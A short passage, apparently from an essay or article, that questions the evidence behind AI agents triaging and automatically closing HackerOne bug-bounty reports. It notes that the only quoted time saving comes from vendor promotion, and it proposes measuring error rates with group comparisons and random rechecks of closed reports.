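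Most of the published evidence on AI that helps program owners review reports comes from companies testing their own systems. In *Beyond the Noise*, Prins quotes one HackerOne customer, Veterans United Home Loans, as saying that an AI agent had cut its validation time from 20 minutes to five. The quotation comes from HackerOne's promotion of the agent and doesn't mention errors.

HackerOne could answer some of these questions with data it already has. It introduced automatic closing to one group at a time, so it could compare groups with and without the agents over the same weeks. To find the agents' error rate, people would have to recheck a random sample of the closed reports, including those whose authors never complained.
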